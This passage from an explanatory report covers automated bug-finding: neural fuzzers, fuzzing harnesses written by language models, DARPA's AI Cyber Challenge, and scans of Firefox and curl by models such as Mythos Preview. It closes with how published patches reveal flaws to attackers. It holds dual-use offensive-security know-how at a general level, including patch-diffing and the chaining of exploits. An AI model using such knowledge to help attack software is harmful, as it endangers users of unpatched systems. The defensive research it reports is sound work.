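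Godefroid and colleagues wanted to replace the hand-written grammar. They extracted about 63,000 objects (the text-like units that make up most of a PDF) from 534 PDF files and trained a network to predict each character from the ones before it, much as the 2016 password network did. The longest training run took about ten hours. At its best, the network produced objects that the PDF reader in Microsoft's Edge browser accepted 97 percent of the time.

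The network's files were valid too often to be good tests, because valid files exercise little of the error-handling code, where many bugs are. The network also produced the same object every time if it always chose the most likely next character. So the researchers added deliberate mistakes. When the network gave its chosen character a probability above 90 percent, their method replaced it one time in ten with the least likely character. The reader accepted 68 percent of the resulting files.

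With 30,000 files, this method reached 567,634 distinct instructions in the reader. Randomly changing bytes in existing PDF objects reached 564,195, so the gain was 0.6 percent. None of these experiments found a bug, but a longer run of 300,000 files over nearly five days found one, which Microsoft fixed. That run used the network's objects with random changes added, and the paper reports no equally long run without the network for comparison.

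The test was hard because Microsoft had already fuzzed the reader for months and fixed the bugs it found. Microsoft's fuzzing team had also supplied the 534 files, chosen from a larger collection for the variety of code they reached. The network therefore learned from seeds that experts had chosen, much as Hashcat's best result against KoreLogic depended on a researcher's rules.

### Learning the program's behavior

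NEUZZ aimed at a different skill, knowing which bytes to change. She and colleagues trained a network to imitate the program under test. Its input is the bytes of a file, and its output is a prediction of which edges the program will use on that file. Real programs behave abruptly, since one changed byte can send them down another path, but a network's output changes smoothly. It is therefore possible to calculate, for each edge i and byte j, the gradient

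∂f_i / ∂x_j

which measures how strongly a small change in byte x_j affects the predicted use of edge i. The fuzzer then concentrates on the bytes with the largest gradients. As it finds new behavior, it retrains the network on that too.

The paper illustrates this with a program that computes 3^(a+b) and has a bug that appears only when the result is between 1 and 2, which requires a + b to be between 0 and about 0.63. A fuzzer that has produced results only below 1 and above 2 gets no guidance from them, but the network fits a smooth curve between those results that can be followed to inputs that trigger the bug.

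She et al. reported that in 24-hour runs on each of ten real programs, NEUZZ reached three times as many edges as any of ten rival fuzzers and found 31 bugs that the others missed.

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested the approach again on 23 programs. AFL, an older standard fuzzer, beat NEUZZ on 20 of them. They attributed the difference from the original results partly to the original experiments, which had compared NEUZZ with weak competitors and used a slow setup for running the programs. A slow setup probably makes a method like this look better, because the time a network spends choosing each input matters less when each run takes long. A slow hash favors learned password guessers for the same reason.

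Nicolae and colleagues also found a problem with the idea itself. The network was good at predicting coverage only for code that nearly every input reaches. A fuzzer needs predictions for rare edges, but the training data contain few examples of those and none of edges that no input has reached. Their improved version, Neuzz++, did better than the original, but standard fuzzers still almost always beat it.

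In *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (2024), She, Pei and colleagues, who developed NEUZZ, called the main conclusion of the re-evaluation entirely wrong. They listed what they said were fatal bugs in the re-evaluation, including errors in how it collected the training data and the results. If they are right about the bugs, the figure of 20 out of 23 is unreliable. But their own rerun covered only four programs and compared NEUZZ only with plain AFL, an old fuzzer, which is too little evidence to support a threefold lead over ten other fuzzers. Independent researchers tested NEUZZ on 28 open-source projects and also found its coverage quite inconsistent. It probably helps on some programs, but by much less than its developers first reported.

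Even if NEUZZ had worked as claimed, it would have passed on little expertise, because its network learns how a single program branches and has to be retrained for each new program. A network that has learned how people choose passwords, by contrast, is useful against many sites.

### Language models that write harnesses

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously and report the bugs to their maintainers. In August 2023 its team started using language models to write harnesses. At first the models only drafted the code and fixed compilation errors. By January 2024 they were reliably improving coverage in 160 projects, but Google could not get them to produce a working harness for many others.

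The team then gave the models more information about each project, such as its type definitions and existing tests, and let the models run their harnesses and learn from the results. By November 2024 the models could do everything on Google's list except fix the flaws. They had added coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, reaching more than 370,000 lines of code that fuzzing had not reached before. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

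These harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities, about one for every 14,000 lines of code coverage gained, in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. The best known was in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet depends on. Google reported it on September 16, 2024, and a fix came out a month later. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google judged that no existing human-written harness could have found it.

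Another bug was in cJSON, a small library for parsing JSON, in a function that already had a human-written harness. The model's harness exercised the function differently. Part of the models' contribution was therefore more harnesses. An expert could have written either one, but few people write a second harness for the same function.

The network in Learn&Fuzz needed 63,000 examples to learn one format. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of code, and can write a first harness for a library from the library's source. Programmers take years to acquire this kind of expertise, and Google got it without training a model on fuzzing.

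### False crashes and the price of a harness

Models still make mistakes that an experienced harness author would avoid. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes HarnessAgent, a system that picks up to 300 security-relevant functions in a project and writes harnesses for them. It found several bugs in exiv2, an image metadata library, and the project has fixed them. It also produced false crashes because the models got a library's assumptions wrong, such as which code owns a piece of memory.

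*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes a system designed to prevent false crashes, yet 44 of the 81 crashes its harnesses produced were caused by the harnesses themselves. The other 37 were real library bugs. The system's developers corrected the faulty harnesses and did not report those 44 crashes, so maintainers did not have to investigate 81 reports to find 37 bugs.

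Model fees came to about $800, including reruns to generate better seeds, or roughly $22 per real bug, not counting processor time and the human effort of checking. The system also ranked the code by how dangerous it looked. When its developers ran 25 extra harnesses for lower-ranked code in five projects, they found no new memory-safety crashes, so a few well-chosen harnesses had already found what fuzzing would find there in the time allowed.

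### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated bug-finding was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. DARPA held a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but it used simplified programs for a computer architecture invented for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, as the winning team's paper *ATLANTIS* (2025) explains, and required finalists to publish their systems.

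The organizers planted flaws in that software. Most were modeled on old flaws but newly written, so that a language model could not answer from memory. Entrants' systems had to find and patch the flaws with no human help. To prove a flaw existed, a system submitted an input that made the program misbehave, typically by crashing it. A patch could earn six points and a proof two, because a patch saves a developer more work.

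Forty-two teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA (2024) reported that their systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 in the August 2024 semifinal. The systems also found one real bug, in the database engine SQLite. Seven teams went on to the final, each with up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model credits. Their systems ran for about 143 hours and analyzed 54 million lines of C and Java code.

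DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final, as corrected after a recount of the planted flaws:

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 63 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 (86%) | 18 |
| Patched | 43 (68%) | 11 |

Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the contest by organizers and finalists, counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

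DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task, where a task was any successful submission: a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle tying these together. Seven teams could all succeed on the same flaw, so this is not the cost of finding one. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 altogether, $82,000 of it on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, planted and real. It is still much less than the roughly $17,000 in wages for the month of searching that exploit developers described to RAND, but those developers were looking for flaws worth weaponizing, while the contest required only a crash.

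### How much of it was ordinary fuzzing

All seven systems ran many ordinary fuzzers in parallel, so to see what the fuzzers could have done alone, Zhang and colleagues ran standard fuzzing without a language model on the harnesses that led to planted flaws. They ran each harness on 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated this three times.

| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
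| Fuzzing alone found them | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the contest systems found them | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found them | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |

By this count, ordinary fuzzing could find 32 of the 54 planted flaws that the contest systems found. The experiment used 8,906 processor-hours, which cost about $450 at five cents an hour. However, Zhang and colleagues pointed the fuzzers at the right harnesses out of the contest's 301, an advantage the teams lacked.

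Language models probably account for most of the other 22. They did best on the highly structured inputs, such as XML, that Java programs tend to read and that random changes handle worst. The models could work out a format from the source code and write a short script to produce valid examples. They could also get through compression or text encodings between the input and the flaw. Fifteen of the 22 came from tasks in which the system received a recent code change and had to find out whether it had introduced a flaw, which suits a model that can read the change. Zhang and colleagues did not remove components one at a time, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

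The contest scores are a poor measure of how well these techniques work. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin largely because its system kept working for all six days while others broke down. The network analyzer Wireshark, one of the contest projects, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled and probably crashed two of the strongest rival systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system running standard methods reliably would have placed in the top three.

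The contest also did not test harness-writing, which Google had been automating. Organizers supplied the harnesses and did not score the five tasks whose software had none.

### What happened when defenders fuzzed at scale

On widely used open-source code, the available evidence suggests that fuzzing has helped defenders more than attackers. People in the security field once expected the opposite, because a criminal can download a fuzzer as easily as a software company can. By late 2024, OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years. Nobody publishes a matching count of the flaws attackers found by fuzzing, so a direct comparison is impossible.

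The defenders had the source code and could test each change soon after a programmer made it. One company paid for the machines, and each fix removed the flaw for every attacker at once. Computing cost alone would not have kept attackers away, because repeating 200,000 hours of fuzzing at five cents per processor-hour costs $10,000, less than a working exploit. But the attacker would mostly be rediscovering bugs that the project had already fixed. Godefroid and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the Edge reader, where almost two days of fuzzing per experiment found nothing.

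This protection covers only the bugs that the defender's own methods can find. The OpenSSL flaw survived years of fuzzing until somebody wrote a new kind of harness, and an attacker with the same language model could have written it first. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared the fuzzer Fuzzilli with BigSleep, a bug-finding system that uses a language model, on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In six months Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep found 45, with only 25 percent in common. This kind of comparison tends to underestimate overlap, and dedicated experiments put it nearer 60 percent. Even at 60 percent, a company that runs only one of the two would miss many vulnerabilities that an attacker could find with the other, and Groß recommends running both.

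Finding more bugs also makes more work for maintainers, who must write the fixes and look after the harnesses, as Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing*. OSS-Fuzz has now reported tens of thousands of bugs, and Google is turning to automated patches for this reason. But when Zhang and colleagues had a general-purpose coding agent from 2025 patch the contest's planted flaws, experts found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic test were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying mistake in place. The more careful contest systems got the error rate down to between 16 and 21 percent, and newer models presumably do better, but maintainers still have to read such patches before accepting them.

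### The software that was left out

OSS-Fuzz covers open-source projects that someone has connected to it. Large vendors fuzz their own closed products, as Microsoft did with Edge and Google does with Chrome. That leaves out small open-source libraries with no harness, programs that one company wrote for its own use, and the software inside cheap devices. The five tasks that the contest dropped because they lacked harnesses are a fair sample of the software left out. They included FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, networking code that many such devices use.

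Fuzzing also misses whole classes of mistakes. It detects crashes, hangs and errors that checking tools can catch while the program runs. A bug that lets the wrong customer see an invoice causes none of these, so a fuzzer will miss it unless someone has written a check for that rule.

When harnesses take less work to write, defenders can test some of the neglected software. After the contest, DARPA and ARPA-H offered finalists $1.4 million more to look for flaws in important open-source packages, with at most $10,000 per project. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, had found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects by February, mostly using existing harnesses. It has since begun writing new ones for projects that had barely been fuzzed.

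An attacker can do the same, since Google has published its harness-writing framework and the finalists had to publish their systems. The attacker gains little on a heavily fuzzed library, but the first person to spend a few hundred dollars on an unfuzzed one gets the easy bugs. Unlike a defender, a criminal doesn't have to persuade maintainers or write patches. Because these tools work from source code, the most exposed programs are open-source ones with few volunteers, especially where a manufacturer has copied the code into a product and seldom updates it. Closed-source software is safer from this method because outsiders usually have no source code from which to write a harness.

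## Finding vulnerabilities in source code: Firefox, curl and general-purpose models

A fuzzer detects a flaw only when some input makes the program fail. Specialists find many of the remaining flaws by reading the source code and working out what it would do in situations nobody has tried. General-purpose models became good at this in early 2026. The developers of the Firefox browser and of curl, a program that transfers files over the internet, have both described what happened when models read their code, and at first sight their results seem very different.

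### What a reader sees that a fuzzer misses

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw in how Firefox handled tables on web pages. A page can make a table cell stretch over all the remaining rows. Firefox kept a number related to the table's layout in a field that could hold values up to 65,535, and it normally cut larger numbers down to fit. The stretching cell bypassed that check, so a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed the field. Fuzzers missed the flaw for years, even though the test that shows it is tiny. A coverage-guided fuzzer probably gets no sign that it is getting closer, because Firefox runs much the same code for the 60,000th row as for the tenth.

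Other flaws cause no crash. Firefox handles each website in a sandbox, a process with few rights, and keeps a privileged parent process for jobs such as opening files. One flaw let a sandboxed process already controlled by an attacker send a wallpaper image to the parent for decoding. The decoding works, but any mistake in the image decoder would then happen inside the privileged process. To see the danger, someone reading the code has to ask which process should trust which data.

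Static analyzers, which search source code for known patterns of mistakes, don't address that kind of question either. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, lists things that language models can do and the older analyzers can't. The models can detect when a comment describes one behavior and the code does another. They can find code that breaks the rules of other people's libraries or the specifications of network protocols. They can also check code for operating systems on which the project can't run its analyzers. A human specialist needs years to build up the knowledge these checks require.

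Mozilla, which develops Firefox, used an effort-based defense that relied on this knowledge being rare. Its post *The zero-days are numbered* describes having elite researchers read source code as effective but slow and limited by scarce expertise. Mozilla had long considered it unrealistic to eliminate every exploit, and aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

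### How Mozilla put models to work

Mozilla had previously used GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code, but they reported too many flaws that did not exist. In early 2026 Anthropic used a newer public model, Claude Opus 4.6, to scan nearly 6,000 C++ files, and submitted 112 reports. According to dig.watch's *Anthropic and Mozilla collaborate to uncover critical Firefox vulnerabilities*, the model found 22 new vulnerabilities in two weeks, including 14 of high severity, nearly a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

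Mozilla then built its own pipeline on top of the machines it already used for fuzzing. Each copy of the model had to find a flaw in one assigned file and write a test that triggered it. The model could run its test, see what happened and try again. Findings that the model couldn't reproduce did not count, which removed most of the false reports that had spoiled the earlier attempts. Much of the evidence came from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory in a running program. Tests for sandbox escapes assumed that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process, as Mozilla's reward program for outside researchers also does.

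Engineers first watched the model work and adjusted its instructions, then ran many copies in parallel. They also had to remove duplicates, track the bugs, judge their severity and get the fixes released. Mozilla regards these parts of the pipeline as specific to each project, and built them in close contact with the engineers who received the reports. When Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla could put the new model into a pipeline that already worked.

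### Where April's 423 fixes came from

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, and its breakdown lets readers separate the model's share from the rest. It includes 111 bugs split roughly evenly among three groups, or about 37 each.

| Who or what found the bug | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
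| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in 2025, between 17 and 31 each month, according to counts on software developer Simon Willison's weblog. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March, and more in April than in all of 2025. Without its model pipeline, Mozilla would still have fixed about 78 bugs in April, three times the usual number, though some of the outside reporters were surely using models too.

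Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla generally does not build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the flaw. Instead, it looks at the kind of memory error and assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort. This is sensible for a defender, who would rather fix a harmless bug than overlook a dangerous one, but it means that a high rating does not show that a bug alone would let an attacker take over a computer. An attacker usually needs at least one flaw to run code in the sandbox, another to get out of it, and some way past the operating system's protections.

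Official vulnerability counts are an even worse guide. Most public vulnerabilities get an identifier called a CVE number. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under only three of these numbers. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each bug. They warn that CVE counts alone do not measure security, because no rule requires companies to assign numbers to flaws they find themselves. The jump in Firefox's CVE count therefore comes partly from a change in how Mozilla reports bugs.

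### Nothing beyond an expert, and no end yet

Mozilla said it had found no type or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. It also said it hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Both are the judgments of a team that has spent years studying the work of top researchers, but the first is harder to check. Mozilla can check the second by asking whether a person could have found each of the 271 bugs. It can't list the bugs that the model missed, so the first claim depends on the team's sense of which bugs remain.

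If the second claim holds, the model's advantage is the number of flaws it can find, not a new kind of insight. A specialist who needs a month to find a flaw, as the exploit developers told RAND, would need more than 22 years to find 271, and there are few such specialists. Some of the bugs had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years, and one was in code that both Mozilla and outsiders had fuzzed heavily.

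Mozilla argued that defenders can now hope to find every defect, because the number of defects is finite. When people could find flaws that machines could not, an attacker could spend months on a single bug and be fairly sure that no defender would find it first. That advantage disappears if machines can find everything people can. Mozilla cautioned that AI-written code might become too complicated for people to understand, which would create new bugs as fast as the models found the old ones.

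The supply of Firefox vulnerabilities has shown no sign of running out since April. Mozilla has made more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same months of 2025, according to Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026), a Russian news report on a Mozilla post. If Mozilla counted as before, that is about 1,400 fixes by the end of October, 560 of them from February to April. The remaining 800 or more average about 140 a month, which is below the April peak but still about six times the 2025 rate. The October 27 release alone fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026).

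According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its own security model had found 81 flaws that Mozilla's months of scanning had missed, and Mozilla rated them high severity. Some may be in code written since the spring, but the rest are bugs that Mythos Preview and the models used alongside it missed. Similarly, in the comparison of a fuzzer and a language model on Chrome, each found many flaws that the other didn't.

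### One flaw in curl

curl is much smaller than a browser. It has about 176,000 lines of C, not counting blank ones, and its developers have rewritten the average line more than four times. They estimate that it runs in thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. They had also fuzzed it for years, paid for outside audits and, in the eight to ten months before May 2026, gone over it with three other AI tools: Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Those tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, among them probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

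Stenberg expected a long list of flaws when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code for him. The report he received on May 6 listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After a few hours of work, curl's security team confirmed only one, of low severity. Three of the others were documented behavior, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He saw no sign that it was notably better at finding flaws than the tools before it, but he insisted that all the modern tools are far better than the old analyzers.

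His conclusion about the model goes further than one scan can support. The two projects differ in several ways that would have produced a gap in results even if the model had performed equally well on both.

Size is the plainest of them. Firefox has on the order of ten million lines of C and C++. If 271 vulnerabilities came out of ten million lines, a program of curl's size would be expected to yield

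271 × 176,000 / 10,000,000 ≈ 5

so the gap to explain is between five and one. A browser is also a harder program to get right, line for line. It runs code written by strangers, shares data between processes, and has to keep track of which pieces of memory are still in use while a hostile page changes them.

As Stenberg says, earlier tools had already found the bugs in curl that were easy to find. Mythos Preview was the fourth model-based tool to go through the code in a year, whereas Mozilla's pipeline was new and many parts of Firefox had never been read by a machine.

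The two scans also differed in effort and method. Mozilla's engineers spent months improving a pipeline in which the model ran its own tests, and they ran it on file after file. An outsider scanned curl once, using copies of the model that read files in parallel and then reread the source to check each suspected flaw. Nothing in the curl report suggests that the model ran tests to confirm its findings. Tests might well have exposed the three false positives, and they might have found flaws that reading missed.

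Finally, the two projects count security bugs differently. Mozilla treats a memory error as a security bug unless there is reason not to. curl's team asks whether the flaw could hurt a real user, and has been making that standard stricter. Some of Mozilla's 271 security bugs would not have met curl's standard.

### curl's total by November

The small yield in May was a poor guide to how many flaws curl had left. By late May the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a single release in October fixed 22. By November the team had confirmed 81 that year. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that engineers at Aisle have found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group, and that every report sent to the project in recent months involved AI in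 some way.

By then curl had 185,000 lines, so its 81 confirmed vulnerabilities come to one for every 2,300 lines. Firefox's roughly 1,400 fixes, spread over ten million lines, come to one for every 7,000. The comparison is crude, but it contradicts the impression left by the May scan. Over the whole year, more flaws per line were found in curl, a small and heavily audited program, than in Firefox, because many researchers using many tools found flaws that the one scan had not.

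Almost all of curl's flaws were minor. The exception was a mistake in its code for HTTP/2, a protocol that lets several transfers share one connection. curl could keep using memory after releasing it, and under the right conditions a malicious server could exploit this to run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg's team rated the flaw's severity high, the first such rating since October 2023, but thought a successful attack extremely difficult and a crash much more likely. A researcher at Anthropic found the flaw with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that examines open-source projects, and reported it on September 15. Mythos Preview's scan in May had covered HTTP/2 and reported no memory-safety flaws, so it missed this one unless the mistake entered the code over the summer.

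After curl enrolled in the scanning service, Anthropic sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave organizations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. The program, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts twelve large technology companies among the launch partners and about 150 organizations that joined later. The roughly 50 partners of the first month found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project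 Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Few outsiders can check these numbers, because partners wait for users to update before giving details.

By May 22, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which Mythos Preview estimated to be of high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, then began to check them.

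| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | High or critical findings |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that maintainers asked to receive unchecked. Based on the share of checked findings that held up, Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be real and serious. That estimate is sound only if the findings checked first are typical of the rest.

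Maintainers had fixed 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic says this is partly because most reports were still within the customary 90-day limit and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But it also describes a shortage of people. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic concluded that progress used to depend on how fast people could find vulnerabilities and now depends on how fast they can check, report and fix them.

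Companies with paid staff and control of their own code had less trouble fixing flaws. Users of Claude Security, a commercial scanning tool that runs on a public model, fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. In open-source software, the people who fix flaws are mostly volunteers, and they don't control how many reports they get.

Little of the queue was cleared over the summer. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Even 421 is 1.6 percent of the findings. Eighteen flaws had already been fixed by the time Anthropic reported them.

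Garrity also doubts that more than nine in ten of Anthropic's checked findings are real, since the ledger holds more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That comparison is weak because maintainers had not yet dealt with most of the entries. The 245 withdrawn entries are 9 percent of the ledger, about the error rate that Anthropic reports. The ledger's severity ratings are a bigger problem. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

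Stenberg's team agreed that 41 of the 45 reports to curl (91 percent) pointed to something worth fixing, which is almost exactly the rate that Anthropic gives for Mythos Preview. It accepted 11 percent of the reports as vulnerabilities. The mistakes that the models report are usually real, but the models are much less reliable at judging whether those mistakes matter, so supporters and skeptics can both quote accurate numbers.

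### What checking costs

Neither Mozilla nor Anthropic gives a cost per finding in these accounts. The cost of running the model is probably the smaller part. If d is the model's cost per report, t the cost of having a person check it, and r the share of reports that turn out to be vulnerabilities, then each confirmed vulnerability costs

(d + t) / r

Suppose each report costs $20 in model fees, close to the $22 per bug for the machine-written fuzzing harnesses, and takes half a day of a specialist's time, about $400 at the daily rate used earlier. A confirmed vulnerability then costs about $3,800 at curl's rate of 11 percent, or about $670 at the 62 percent that remained serious after checking in Project Glasswing. Free model use would lower these figures by only 5 percent. Better judgment about which bugs matter, or any automatic check that saved the specialist's half day, would reduce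 them several-fold.

The calculation leaves out fixing the flaws, which takes the most work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but curl has only a handful of maintainers. By May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, about double the rate of 2025, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on them. The project refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July so that its people could recover. Since October 26 it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

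### How far the skill has spread

The companies with the strongest models have tried to limit this skill to people they trust. OpenAI trained its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol further on tasks such as finding zero-days, and trained it to refuse fewer risky requests. Only approved customers can use the result, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI placed the same limit on the later GPT-6 Cyber, which also combines general-purpose and specialized training.

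Much of this skill was already available outside these programs. Opus 4.6 was a public model when it found the 22 Firefox flaws, and Mozilla used it to find more before Mythos Preview arrived. Tools unrelated to Project Glasswing found most of curl's vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and criticizes Anthropic for asking the public to trust numbers without releasing the details.

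In Firefox, by contrast, Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities and Opus 4.6 found 22, but the searches differed in more than the model. Anthropic's researchers found the 22 in two weeks, working from outside Mozilla, while Mozilla's engineers found the 271 with a pipeline they had refined on their own code. Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them. A fair test would run the same pipeline with each model on the same old version of Firefox. Until somebody publishes one, it is reasonable to think that Mythos Preview was better than the public models of its time, but by much less than the twelvefold difference in these counts. Anthropic acknowledges that public models can already find many vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they are worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them.

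In 2025, the security vendor Forescout tested many models and found that 55 percent failed at basic vulnerability research and 93 percent failed at developing an exploit. Forescout sells protection against attacks and so gains from public interest in the subject, but these figures were not alarming. The 7 percent that succeeded matter more than the 93 percent that failed, because attackers do not pick models at random. The results were also out of date within a year. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that all modern models are good at finding flaws and that anyone with time and curiosity can now do it.

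Mozilla provides the best clue to how far downloadable models lag behind stronger ones. Antipov reports that the company has seen signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some of the flaws stronger models found earlier, once the fixes are public. GLM comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, which has published earlier versions for download. The report on GLM 5.3 came out at the end of October, about six months after Mythos Preview's Firefox findings were published in April.

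The lag in finding new flaws could be longer or shorter than six months. Exploiting a flaw from its published fix is much easier than finding it in ten million lines of code. If GLM 5.3 can so far do only the first, the lag is longer. If it can do both, the lag is shorter, and Mozilla has not noticed this or has not reported it. Either way, Mozilla thinks early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. That head start helps only with flaws that are fixed in time, and most of the flaws reported in open-source software were still unfixed after five months.

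### Who did the expert's work

People still did a good deal of skilled work in both of the large efforts.

| Job | Firefox | Open-source scans in Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Mozilla's staff, helped by automatic signals | Anthropic, which picked the projects |
| Building the set-up | Mozilla's engineers, over several months | Anthropic |
| Finding the flaw and explaining it | The model | The model |
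| Checking that it was real | A test written by the model, then staff | Mostly outside security firms |
| Judging how serious it was | Mozilla's staff | Security firms and maintainers, who often disagreed with the model |
| Writing and releasing the fix | More than 100 contributors | Maintainers, many of them volunteers |

The model took over the scarcest skill, reading unfamiliar code and spotting the line likely to be flawed. Stenberg says it also took over writing a test that proves the flaw, which used to be difficult for reporters and now takes very little effort. People still have to judge the findings, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a program run with the security firm Trail of Bits, pays for human engineers to review what the models find and help write fixes.

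Building the set-up also took expertise, but only once, so in the terms of the first section that expertise is a fixed cost. This cost is falling, since Anthropic now offers its own tools to selected customers and Cisco has published a specification for others to build on. Mozilla advises other projects to begin with very simple instructions and improve from there.

Most of the remaining work falls to defenders. The maintainers of curl have to read all 45 reports to find the five that matter, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw and can ignore the rest.

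An attacker still has to chain several flaws together to compromise a browser, though, and Mozilla's logs contain some evidence that a design change can block models' attacks. In recent years, outside researchers had found several clever escapes from Firefox's sandbox that worked by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript builds its objects. Mozilla changed the privileged process so that nobody could alter its prototypes, instead of fixing each escape separately. When its engineers later read the models' logs, they found many attempts at the same kind of escape, which that change had stopped.

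## Turning published patches into attacks

A published security fix contains clues to the flaw it repairs, which attackers can use to develop an n-day exploit. Users are safe from the exploit if they install the fix first. For years they usually had weeks to update, because developing an exploit from a fix took a skilled person.

### How a fix gives away the flaw

Most security fixes add something that was missing. To repair the table flaw in Firefox, for example, Mozilla had to add a check that keeps numbers above 65,535 out of a field that couldn't hold them. Someone who sees that check knows that older copies accept larger numbers. In open-source software, anyone can read the change, often with a comment and a test beside it. With closed software, attackers compare the compiled program before and after the update, a practice called patch-diffing.

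After comparing the two versions, the attacker still has to find the change that matters, because an update can also change hundreds of functions for reasons unrelated to security. The attacker then has to work out which external input reaches the flawed code, and turn a crash into a working exploit. That last step alone took the exploit writers in the RAND study a median of 22 days, though they were working on flaws they had found themselves.

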